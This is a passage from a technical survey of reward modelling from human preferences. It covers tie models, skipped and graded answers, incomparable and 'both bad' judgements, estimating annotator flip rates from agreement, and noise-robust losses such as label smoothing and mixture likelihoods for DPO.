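A team therefore needs to know whether skips are related to the answers they replace. It can return a random sample of skipped queries to the annotators and ask which side they lean towards. If the leanings are as lopsided as the ordinary answers to pairs with similar predicted differences, the team can safely discard the skips. If they are closer to even, the skips behave like Rao-Kupper ties, and the team should model them. If they favour the opposite side from the ordinary answers, the team has to use the leanings themselves. The "negligibly better/ unsure" grade in *Llama 2* collects such leanings without a second round.

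### Experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues compared several treatments using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The difference between two responses' rewards replaces $d$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

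For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They trained in three ways: on the clear pairs alone, on all pairs counting the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner, and on all pairs with a tie model ($\theta=3$ or $\nu=1$, which gives equally good translations a 50% chance of a tie).

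The next table shows how well the trained models distinguished clear pairs from ties in new data, at the setting that worked best for this. The Davidson row uses the Davidson formula to decide which pairs are ties, and the other rows use the Rao-Kupper formula.

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Spread of $d$ on ties (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
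| Ties discarded | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| A winner named for each tie | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Davidson | 80% | 68% | 2.0 |

The model trained without ties almost always predicted a near-certain preference between tied translations. Because the ties contributed no gradient, they could not correct these predictions. A reward difference of 13 means a predicted probability of more than 99.999% that an annotator will prefer one of two practically equal translations.

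The effect on the translations themselves was smaller. Naming a winner for each tie produced worse translations than discarding the ties. Chen and colleagues found that the two tie models produced translations about as good as discarding the ties did, while changing the original language model less. They saw the same pattern in a second translation task and in summarisation. Staying close to the original model limits side effects, but these results give no reason to expect better output from modelling ties than from discarding them. Chen and colleagues did not test half-and-half labels, since every tie in the ordinary DPO runs had a named winner.

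Liu, Ge and Zhu found a larger benefit, on weaker evidence. They had two language models judge which pairs in a public dataset of over 160,000 comparisons were ties. One labelled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553 (roughly 0.5% and 2%), far below the 30–40% of draws among Chatbot Arena's human users. Training on the full dataset would have shown almost no difference with so few ties, so they built smaller datasets with varying shares of ties. The more ties a dataset contained, the more often a judge preferred the responses of the model trained with Rao-Kupper, and the advantage was clearest when the data consisted only of ties. An all-tie dataset heavily favours Rao-Kupper, because the ordinary method can learn only from arbitrary winners.

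They also tried to correct the underestimation in data without recorded ties by solving their formula for the true difference during training. On a very small language model, this raised accuracy on test preferences from 53% to 60% with $\theta=5$. The starting accuracy is barely above chance, so the gain may be due more to that model than to the correction. On a larger model, two judges preferred the corrected model's responses in 56% and 54% of the decided cases.

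In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos and could answer "tie" separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched its text prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model gave many tied pairs large score differences. A Rao-Kupper model with $\theta=5$, trained under the same settings, gave most tied pairs differences near zero and kept large differences for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* later adopted the same loss for its video reward model, for the same reason.

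At $\theta=5$, equally good videos tie two thirds of the time, which suits data with many ties. Ties also make accuracy harder to interpret. On the motion-quality test set, scoring videos at random was 59% accurate with ties included, because the test uses whichever tie threshold gives the highest accuracy. Random scoring presumably did best when nearly every pair was called a tie. Liu, Liu and colleagues' reward model reached 66%, a lead of 7 percentage points, compared with 25 points (75% against 50%) on pairs with a clear winner.

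*RENEW* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of discarding with half-and-half labels, though in a different setting. It trains learned dynamics models on preferences between predictions, with labels from a program that prefers the more accurate prediction and declares a tie if both are equally wrong. Over five runs per condition, the final prediction errors (lower is better) were:

| Environment and method | Ties discarded | Ties labelled half-and-half |
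|---|---|---|
| Maze, simple baseline | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze, *RENEW* | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding puzzle, simple baseline | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding puzzle, *RENEW* | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban, simple baseline | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban, *RENEW* | 0.078 | 0.085 |

The largest difference, in the box-pushing game Sokoban, favours half-and-half labels by 25%, but even there the confidence intervals overlap. These ties were exact, so the half-and-half label was always correct. A person may report a tie between two options that differ slightly, which would make the label slightly wrong.

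### Ties that correct a bad habit

Ties seem most useful when the reward model relies on something irrelevant, such as response length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) made ties for this case by copying the preferred response and changing only its irrelevant features. Each copy is as good as the original, so any difference in reward must come from those features.

In one test, a language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, did not matter but were correlated with quality in the training data, and this correlation was reversed in the test data. The model's accuracy was 74.6% when 500 randomly chosen ties were added to its training data, and 92.1% when the added ties were the 500 with the largest reward differences according to a previously trained model. In a similar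 test with irrelevant emojis, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.4%.

The advantage arises because a tie produces no gradient when the model already scores the two options as equal, but corrects a mistake when the model confidently predicts a winner. The same rule would be riskier with human ties, because a large predicted difference may also mean that the annotator pressed the wrong key. A project could use the predicted difference to decide which ties to show to a second annotator before training on them.

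### Graded answers

Earlier methods adjusted the Bradley-Terry loss for the strength of a graded preference, using numbers that the developers had to choose by hand. *Llama 2* required a larger score difference for stronger preferences. Another method gave stronger preferences more weight, and a third replaced the label of 1 with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

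Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the answers instead. Their model extends the idea behind Rao-Kupper by dividing the scale of perceived differences into intervals, one for each grade. If a grade covers the interval from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d).$$

With two thresholds, at $-\log\theta$ and $\log\theta$, the three intervals give exactly the Rao-Kupper probabilities. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model together. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise a model that already places every answer in the right interval could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds together.

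Suppose "slightly better" covers reward differences from 0.5 to 1.5. If the reward model predicts a difference of 2 and the annotator answers "slightly better", training lowers the predicted difference, with a gradient of magnitude 0.44. A Bradley-Terry loss would treat the answer as an ordinary win and raise the difference, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. The grade therefore corrects an overconfident prediction even though the model predicted the right winner.

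Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on each of the two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Some leads were tiny, such as 80.7% against 80.5%, and in other combinations one of the hand-tuned methods scored clearly higher. The gain in predicting grades was much larger. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best of the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

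Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their reward model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for a Bradley-Terry model. This result is harder to interpret because the two models' scores may be on different scales. The penalty on thresholds keeps scores small, which may account for part of the reduction.

### Incomparable pairs

Thresholds on a single score cannot represent the conflict when one car is faster and the other is safer. Drago and colleagues therefore give each segment several scores, one per objective, and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

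They require any model of such answers to meet three conditions. If one segment is far better on every objective, a preference for it must be the most likely answer. If the two segments are equal on every objective, "equal" must be the most likely. If each segment is far better on at least one objective, "incomparable" must be the most likely.

Their own model meets these conditions by giving each answer a strength. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the segments on $k$ objectives. The strengths are

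$$h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\quad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\quad h_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\quad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt{k}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta,$$

and the probability of each answer is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation $\mathrm{std}(\delta)$ is large when the objectives point in different directions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the annotator gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the annotator is to conflict.

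With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the model separates pairs that a single score treats alike:

| Differences in speed and safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 2 and −2 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 2 and 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |

This makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their conditions has a convex loss for all four answers. A convex loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. In the example, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.25 both at differences of 2 and −2 and at differences of −2 and 2, but it is 1.74 halfway between them, at 0 and 0.

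The loss has two valleys because "incomparable" indicates that each car has an advantage over the other, but not which one is faster. The reward model could assign the advantages either way round, so other comparisons are needed to determine which is right. The lack of convexity matters less for a neural network, because training its weights is a non-convex problem anyway. It matters more for simple reward functions, where a convex loss would guarantee the best fit.

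The model also requires the number of objectives in advance, and it applies only to conflicts between them. Answers such as "cannot judge" should be excluded from it, because an annotator who cannot see the gripper has not reported a conflict. Projects that can name the objectives can take the simpler approach of asking about each one separately, as Liu, Liu and colleagues did for video. This takes more answers per pair but shows directly which side is preferred on each objective. With either method, someone still has to decide how to weigh the objectives before an agent can act on them.

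### "Both bad" sets a level

Recording "both bad" as a tie can train the reward model to raise the score of a segment the annotator rejected. Suppose the model scores two segments 1 and −1. A tie, recorded as a label of 0.5 for each, produces a gradient of magnitude 0.38 on both scores. Training lowers the first score and raises the second equally, so their average stays at zero.

The answer "both bad" means that both scores fall below some standard, so its likelihood must depend on how high the scores are and not only on the difference between them. *EmoPrefer* (2025) ranks models by their wins, losses and ties. It gives each model a positive strength and sets the probability of a tie to a constant divided by the sum of the two strengths and that constant. This makes ties most likely when both models are weak, so the formula has the right form for "both bad" as well.

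Writing the strengths as $e^{R_1}$ and $e^{R_2}$ and the constant as $e^c$ turns this into a likelihood for "both bad":

$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{e^{c}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{c}},\qquad P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{c}}.$$

In effect, the annotator chooses among the two segments and a third option, "both bad", whose score $c$ is the annotator's standard for an acceptable segment. With $c=0$, two segments that score −2 each get the answer "both bad" 79% of the time, and two that score 2 each get it 6% of the time. Training on a "both bad" answer lowers both scores, and it lowers the higher one more. If the scores are 1 and −1, the loss gradient has size 0.67 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

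Adding the same constant to $R_1$, $R_2$ and $c$ changes none of these probabilities, so the project can fix $c$ at zero. A score of zero then means "barely acceptable", which sets the additive constant that comparisons alone can't determine. Under this model, discarding the "both bad" answers, as the HelpSteer projects do, would not bias the remaining comparisons, because their odds are still $e^{R_1-R_2}$. But it would remove the only evidence about the absolute level of the scores.

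If annotators rank the clips and tick "Neither is acceptable" separately, as in the sample instruction sheet, the tick needs its own likelihood. The simplest version assumes that they judge each clip independently:

$$q=\sigma(-R_1)\,\sigma(-R_2).$$

The project then adds $-\log q$ to the comparison loss if the annotator ticked the box and $-\log(1-q)$ if not. Without the second term, training could lower every score by the same amount indefinitely, since this makes every tick more probable and leaves the comparisons unaffected.

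Both likelihoods are untested proposals for preference queries. Annotators may become stricter as the agent improves, in which case one fixed standard will not fit both early and late answers. The standard may also be wrong for the task. In Knox and colleagues' grid world, if annotators found steady walking acceptable, their answers would give each step a positive reward, and the agent would earn the most reward by avoiding the goal.

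### From answer to treatment

| Answer | Treatment | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal" | Rao-Kupper, with $\theta$ learned from the data; a half-and-half label if a simple loss matters more than exact differences | Whether ties become rare when the predicted difference is large |
| A graded preference | Learned thresholds | Whether different groups of annotators need different thresholds |
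| A skip because the clips look alike | Treat as a tie | Whether annotators lean to one side when asked again |
| A skip for a reason unrelated to the choice, such as a video that failed to load | Discard | Whether one kind of behaviour causes most of these skips |
| A skip because the picture is faulty | Leave out of the comparison loss, and use it to train a detector for unreadable frames | Whether the planner also avoids such frames |
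| A skip without a reason | Ask for leanings on a random sample, then discard or model the rest | Whether the leanings match the ordinary answers |
| "Better in different ways" | Several rewards with an "incomparable" answer, or a separate question for each objective | Whether the list of objectives is complete |
| "Both bad" | A likelihood with a fixed standard, plus the ranking if the annotator gave one | Whether the standard changes during the project |

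## Telling labelling errors from real disagreement

Some labels will be wrong even when a project designs its answer options and chooses its queries well. Certain training losses can correct for this, but they need an estimate of the flip rate, which is the probability that a recorded preference is the opposite of the annotator's actual preference. The flip rate is hard to estimate because one person's mistake looks the same in the data as another person's sincere minority opinion. Projects can try to tell the two apart by repeating queries to the same person, giving the same query to several people, adding queries with known answers, and inspecting the labels that a first reward model fits worst.

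### Asking the same person twice

An annotator with a firm preference should give the same answer when asked again, so a changed answer suggests a slip, a guess or an unstable preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of language-model responses to their own questions, where one response in each pair drew on facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept their preference in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first answered "much better" and in 59% of the 29 where they had answered "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance.

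*FARPLS* (2024) tested a new interface for labelling pairs of robot videos, and the people who used it answered more consistently. The 21 people who saw plain videos gave the same answer on 79% of repeated pairs. The 21 who used the new interface, which pointed out key moments such as collisions, did so on 89% but took 39% longer. The new interface also chose the pairs differently and reminded people to concentrate after an inconsistent answer, so it is unclear how much pointing out key moments helped.

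The repeats in *FARPLS* came within a single session, when people may still remember their first answer. Waiting longer makes them less likely to remember but gives them time to change their minds. Swapping the two items also helps, because an annotator who always presses "left" will then contradict every earlier answer instead of looking perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped items this way in a study of how similar people find pairs of responses.

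Repeating a query does not reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both can give consistent answers to repeated queries while judging different things. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 robot scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to participants whose answers are more consistent. This reduces the influence of careless participants but increases that of anyone who consistently misreads the instructions.

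### Estimating a flip rate from agreement

Suppose two annotators share one true preference on every query, and each independently records the opposite 10% of the time. They agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which adds up to 82%. For any flip rate $\varepsilon$, the agreement $A$ is

$$A=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

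An agreement rate of 0.82 gives $(1-0.8)/2=0.1$, the original flip rate. A flip rate of 0.9 would produce the same agreement, so the formula assumes that people are right more often than wrong. The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. If two people agree on 82 of 100 shared queries, the flip rate could plausibly be from 6% to 15%.

The same formula also applies to repeated queries. If every changed answer in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from an independent slip, the 68% consistency would imply a flip rate of 20%.

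Annotators are rarely equally careful, but three of them are enough to estimate a separate flip rate for each. For annotators 1 and 2,

$$2A_{12}-1=(1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2),$$

and the other two pairs give similar equations. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 86% of queries, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 66%. Then $(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2=0.72\times0.36/0.32=0.81$, so annotator 1 has a flip rate of 5%. The others have flip rates of 10% and 30%. A widely used model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 also relies on patterns of agreement. As Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, it estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together.

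All these estimates can go badly wrong if annotators share errors, have different tastes or find some queries much harder than others:

| What really happens | Agreement | Estimated flip rate | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slip independently on 10% of queries | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| They slip as before, and a misleading camera angle makes the worse clip look better on a fifth of queries | 82% | 10% | 26% |
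| Neither ever slips, but they want opposite things on 18% of queries | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Half the queries are obvious, and on the other half both can only guess which clip is better | 75% | 15% | 25% |

In the second row, the camera angle misleads both annotators in the same way on 20% of queries, so it does not lower their agreement. Each picks the worse clip 90% of the time on those queries and 10% of the time on the rest, so the real error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

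Repeats can separate different tastes from slips. Let $R$ be the rate at which people agree with themselves, and $q$ the share of queries on which two people truly prefer opposite clips. If both have the same flip rate on every query,

$$1-2q=\frac{2A-1}{2R-1}.$$

If people agree with themselves 82% of the time ($R$) but with each other only 70% of the time ($A$), the ratio is 0.40/0.64 = 0.625, and $q$ is about 19%. If people remember their earlier answers, $R$ will be too high and the formula will overstate the difference in taste. Errors that everyone makes every time go undetected because they lower neither $A$ nor $R$.

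### Known answers and poorly fitted labels

A query with a known answer can expose an error that labellers share, if the project has a reliable source for the answer, such as a sensor reading that shows a gripper never touched the block. Most such checks are deliberately easy, so they mainly detect inattention and misunderstood instructions. In one round of *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people gave identical responses the top similarity score in 15 of 16 judgements. Yet on the study's ordinary pairs, Krippendorff's alpha for similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

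Annotators can also fail a check because they disagree with its expected answer. If a project used the clip of the car speeding towards a brick wall and expected annotators to ignore the coming crash, those who took the crash into account would fail.

Inspecting the labels with the highest loss, as Rahtz and colleagues did with reward sketches, needs no extra answers from labellers. Slips on clear pairs have a high loss, but so do correct labels on pairs that the model has not learned to judge. Suppose a dataset contains 30 slips on clear pairs and 60 correct labels about a rare hazard, such as a gripper brushing against a hot pan. If the model confidently predicts the opposite answer in all 90 cases, two thirds of the high-loss labels are correct, and deleting all 90 would remove the only evidence about the hazard.

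A high loss on a label is a reason to have someone else answer the same query, without seeing the first answer or the model's prediction. The loss should come from a model that did not train on that label, because a large network can memorise wrong labels and give them a low loss. The method still misses consistent errors, such as a score of 0 for every blurred frame.

### When most labels contradict the reward

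In the Adroit benchmark, a simulated robot hand manipulates objects, for example by turning a pen to a target orientation. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human preference labels for two sets of pen recordings with the benchmark's own reward. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases for pen-human and 55% for pen-cloned. Yang and colleagues call these labels "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's results for Adroit.

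Random error alone cannot raise the expected share of contradictions above half, because even annotators who toss a coin contradict the reward only 50% of the time. The observed share can be higher by chance in a small sample, and Yang and colleagues describe the human dataset as having 100 pairs. If each percentage is based on 100 pairs, coin tosses would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3%. The pen-cloned result is therefore consistent with pure guessing, but the pen-human result suggests that there may be a cause other than chance.

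The annotators may have judged by another criterion. Someone who prefers smooth finger movements, or who looks only at where the pen ends up, could consistently disagree with a reward that adds up scores over all 100 steps of a segment. Their labels would then accurately record a preference that the benchmark does not measure.

Or the labellers may have seen too little. A pen's angle may be hard to judge from video, especially if fingers cover part of it. When the view is unclear, labellers guess, which moves the share who choose the worse clip towards 50%. The view can push that share past 50% only if it makes the worse clip look better.

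de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) show in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* that the view may affect preferences in a consistent direction. Their 31 participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot movements in virtual reality, in video from above and in first-person video. The same person's answers in any two views matched only 67–69% of the time. When the answers differed, people tended to favour shorter, straighter paths on a flat screen than in virtual reality, and these sometimes took the robot closer to a person. However, nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

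The 60% contradiction rate could also have a more mundane explanation. Yang and colleagues do not report how they counted ties. If they counted a tie as a contradiction, 20% ties and random labels on the remaining 80% of pairs would give exactly 60%. Alternatively, if a recording error swapped the two segments, labels that were right 60% of the time would be recorded as wrong 60% of the time.

New annotators could help decide between these explanations by labelling the same pairs from two camera angles and giving their reasons. If they agreed with one another about half the time, the original labels were probably guesses. If they instead agreed 82% of the time but still contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs, their labels would fit a shared criterion that conflicts with the reward on 62.5% of pairs, with a flip rate of 10%.

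### Why people disagree about language-model responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to sort disagreements by cause. It covers HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compare each pair of responses. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. A pair can have several causes of disagreement, and the table omits two causes that affected 5% of pairs or fewer.

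| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
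| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences, not annotation errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it has no category for annotation errors. "Mistakes in a response" refers to faults in the text, which some annotators may miss or consider minor. When two responses differ in length, length is also a plausible explanation for a disagreement, even if an annotator actually pressed the wrong button.

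Labelling slips could account for many of the pairs on which annotators disagree. If four annotators share a preference but each has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong response by mistake, their labels will differ on 34% of pairs. This is not far below the 39% in MultiPref, although MultiPref also allows ties and graded answers. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref's pairs, which is harder to explain by guessing between similar responses. Asking the same people again would show how many of these strong preferences were slips.

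Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, in which a person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model may seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four other cases looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

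This classification depends largely on the content being rated. Inconsistent ratings count as non-attitudes if they are of a greeting, and usually as constructed preferences if they are of a controversial answer. The classification is therefore not independent evidence that people have no preference about greetings. But the repeated ratings show that people can disagree without holding stable, opposing values.

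Experts may also disagree because they apply different normative frameworks, which is how *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) explains their disagreement over the safety of mental-health responses. If so, each expert may be consistent and careful, and further training in the same instructions may not bring them into agreement.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

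Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings from 1 to 5, scored the responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favour one side almost as strongly as if everyone agreed.

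Training a Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's answer, instead of the majority's, did not solve the problem. One reason is that a single score difference cannot distinguish indifference from strong but opposing preferences. Suppose 100 people are indifferent between two responses, while for another pair 50 people favour one response by 3 points and 50 favour the other by 3 points. Answers would divide about evenly for both pairs, so the best-fitting score difference would be about zero for each. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because the indifferent people would repeat their first answer 50% of the time and the others 91% of the time.

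Zhang and colleagues' alternative model gives each response a mean score and a variance, which is large if annotators judge the response very differently. It was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model at predicting individual preferences (66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2) but better at identifying pairs that strongly divided annotators. Given one divided pair and one on which people agreed, it ranked the divided pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry models did so 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The improvement is modest, and a project relying on the new model would still miss many divided pairs.

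### Correcting the minority or keeping it

Treating minority labels as errors is most justified when a query has one right answer, such as whether the gripper touched the block. If three annotators each independently give the wrong label 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites studies in which models of annotator reliability produced high-quality labels even from non-experts and did better than a simple majority vote.

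Majority voting also discards sincere minority preferences. If 40% of people prefer a slower car, a majority vote among 101 annotators will favour the faster one about 98% of the time, and a reward model trained only on the winner cannot learn that the choice was close. *Judging with Confidence* therefore trains models to predict the whole distribution of human answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can collect diverse answers and still lose that diversity if it selects a single target at the end.

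Keeping every answer has the opposite weakness, because it records slips as opinions. With a flip rate of 10%, a preference that everyone shares looks like a 90–10 split. Projects can correct for this if they have estimated the flip rate from repeats. If a share $s$ of the answers favours one side, the share of people who really prefer it is

$$p=\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an observed minority of 26% corresponds to a real minority of 20%, and an observed minority of 10% corresponds to no real minority. The correction applies to groups, so it does not identify which individual labels are wrong.

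Some projects separate errors from disagreement by the type of inconsistency. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that logically contradict the recorded preference, but keeps differences such as one annotator grading a pair "good" and "normal" and another grading it "good" and "bad". This rule is cautious because it deletes only labels that cannot all be right, but it leaves in accidental errors that don't create a contradiction.

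Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier, because they may differ from the others in more than carefulness. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Careful people may recognise more harm, but someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look consistent. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

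A robot still has to act even if its designers keep the full distribution of answers. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose training a small number of policies for different groups of users. Their system assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels, retrains each model mainly on its own group's labels, and repeats both steps. Pooling similar users reduces the effect of individual labelling errors without averaging away the differences between groups. In simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels per user, this method served users better overall than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each person. But the grouping depends only on how people label, so users who misread the instructions in the same way could end up with their own reward model.

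## Noise models and losses for unreliable labels

An estimate of how often labels are wrong helps only if the training loss includes a noise model, which is an assumption about when labeling errors occur. The Bradley-Terry model already contains one. It predicts that people often pick the worse of two segments when they are similar in quality, and almost never when one is much better. It doesn't account for someone pressing the wrong key on an obvious pair.

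### The 10% allowance of 2017

Christiano and colleagues added such an allowance to their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people have some constant probability of making an error, however large the difference. With $d$ again the predicted difference $R_1-R_2$ and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the probability of preferring segment 1 becomes

$$0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05.$$

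At a predicted difference of 10, a label for the worse segment adds 10.0 to the ordinary loss and 3.0 to the loss with the allowance. The size of the gradient with respect to the difference falls even more, from 1.00 to 0.0008, so a mistaken label on a very clear pair has almost no effect. At a difference of 2, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.60.

The same protection makes the reward model's own mistakes harder to correct. If the model is wrong by 10 points, a correct label that contradicts it has the same pull of 0.0008.

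### Four assumptions about error

Most noise models in the literature fall into four types. The table gives the probability that the annotator prefers segment 1 and, where the formula determines it, how often the annotator picks the worse segment.

| Errors depend on | Chance of preferring segment 1 | Example | Error at $d=2$ | Error at $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference in reward | $\sigma(\beta d)$ | $\beta=1/3$ | 34% | 3% |
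| Nothing (constant flip rate) | $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\sigma(-d)$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 20% | 10% |
| The query $x$ | $(1-\varepsilon(x))\sigma(d)+\varepsilon(x)\sigma(-d)$ | Higher $\varepsilon(x)$ for similar clips | Varies | Varies |
| The annotator $k$ | $\sigma(\alpha_k d)$ | $\alpha_k=-1$ | 88% | Nearly 100% |

The constant $\beta$ in the first row is the annotator's rationality. A value of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and 0 gives uniformly random choices. If all annotators have the same $\beta$, the loss needs no correction. With $\beta=1/3$, for example, the reward model learns rewards a third of their true size, which leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the reward model needs more labels to learn these rewards accurately.

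The 2017 allowance belongs in the second row. A random answer is wrong half the time, so a 10% chance of a random answer is equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) propose several versions of the third type. In one, the flip rate is 1 divided by the squared distance between the two segments, capped at 1. In another, it depends on the difference in the robot's joint torques, because violent movements can look unstable and confuse a viewer. A third version flips the labels of the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest. The first and third versions are harsher than ordinary confusion because they reverse every label on the closest pairs, whereas a person who saw no difference would guess and be right half the time.

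For the fourth type, the annotator can have either a trust value $\alpha_k$, as in the table, or a fixed probability $q_k$ of reporting the preference correctly. A careless annotator with $q_k=0.9$ mislabels 10% of pairs, however clear they are, whereas one with a low positive $\alpha_k$ errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones. A negative $\alpha_k$ describes someone who reliably prefers the worse segment.

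### Three uses of a flip rate of 0.2

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare three losses for a known, constant flip rate. They work with DPO, but the formulas also apply to reward models. Let $d$ now be the recorded winner's predicted lead, $L$ the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $L'$ the loss on the reversed label. With a flip rate of 0.2, the losses are

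$$\text{label smoothing: } 0.8L+0.2L',$$
$$\text{mixture: } -\log\big(0.8\,\sigma(d)+0.2\,\sigma(-d)\big),$$
$$\text{unbiased: } \frac{0.8L-0.2L'}{0.6}.$$

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 0.8. Its loss is lowest at $d=\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, so it pulls every recorded winner's lead towards 1.39, even when the lead should be larger. This keeps a network from growing ever more certain of labels it has memorised, but it does not correct for the flipped labels. On average, smoothing has the same effect as randomly flipping another fifth of the labels. If the true difference is 2, the flips alone lower the ordinary estimate to 0.99, and smoothing lowers it further to 0.56.

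The mixture likelihood accounts for the possibility that a label was flipped. Its loss can't exceed $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, and with enough labels it recovers the true difference of 2. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased, along with smoothing, because its average value on flipped data differs from the ordinary loss on clean data. This bias is in the value of the loss, and the minimum is still at the true difference when the flip rate is correct.

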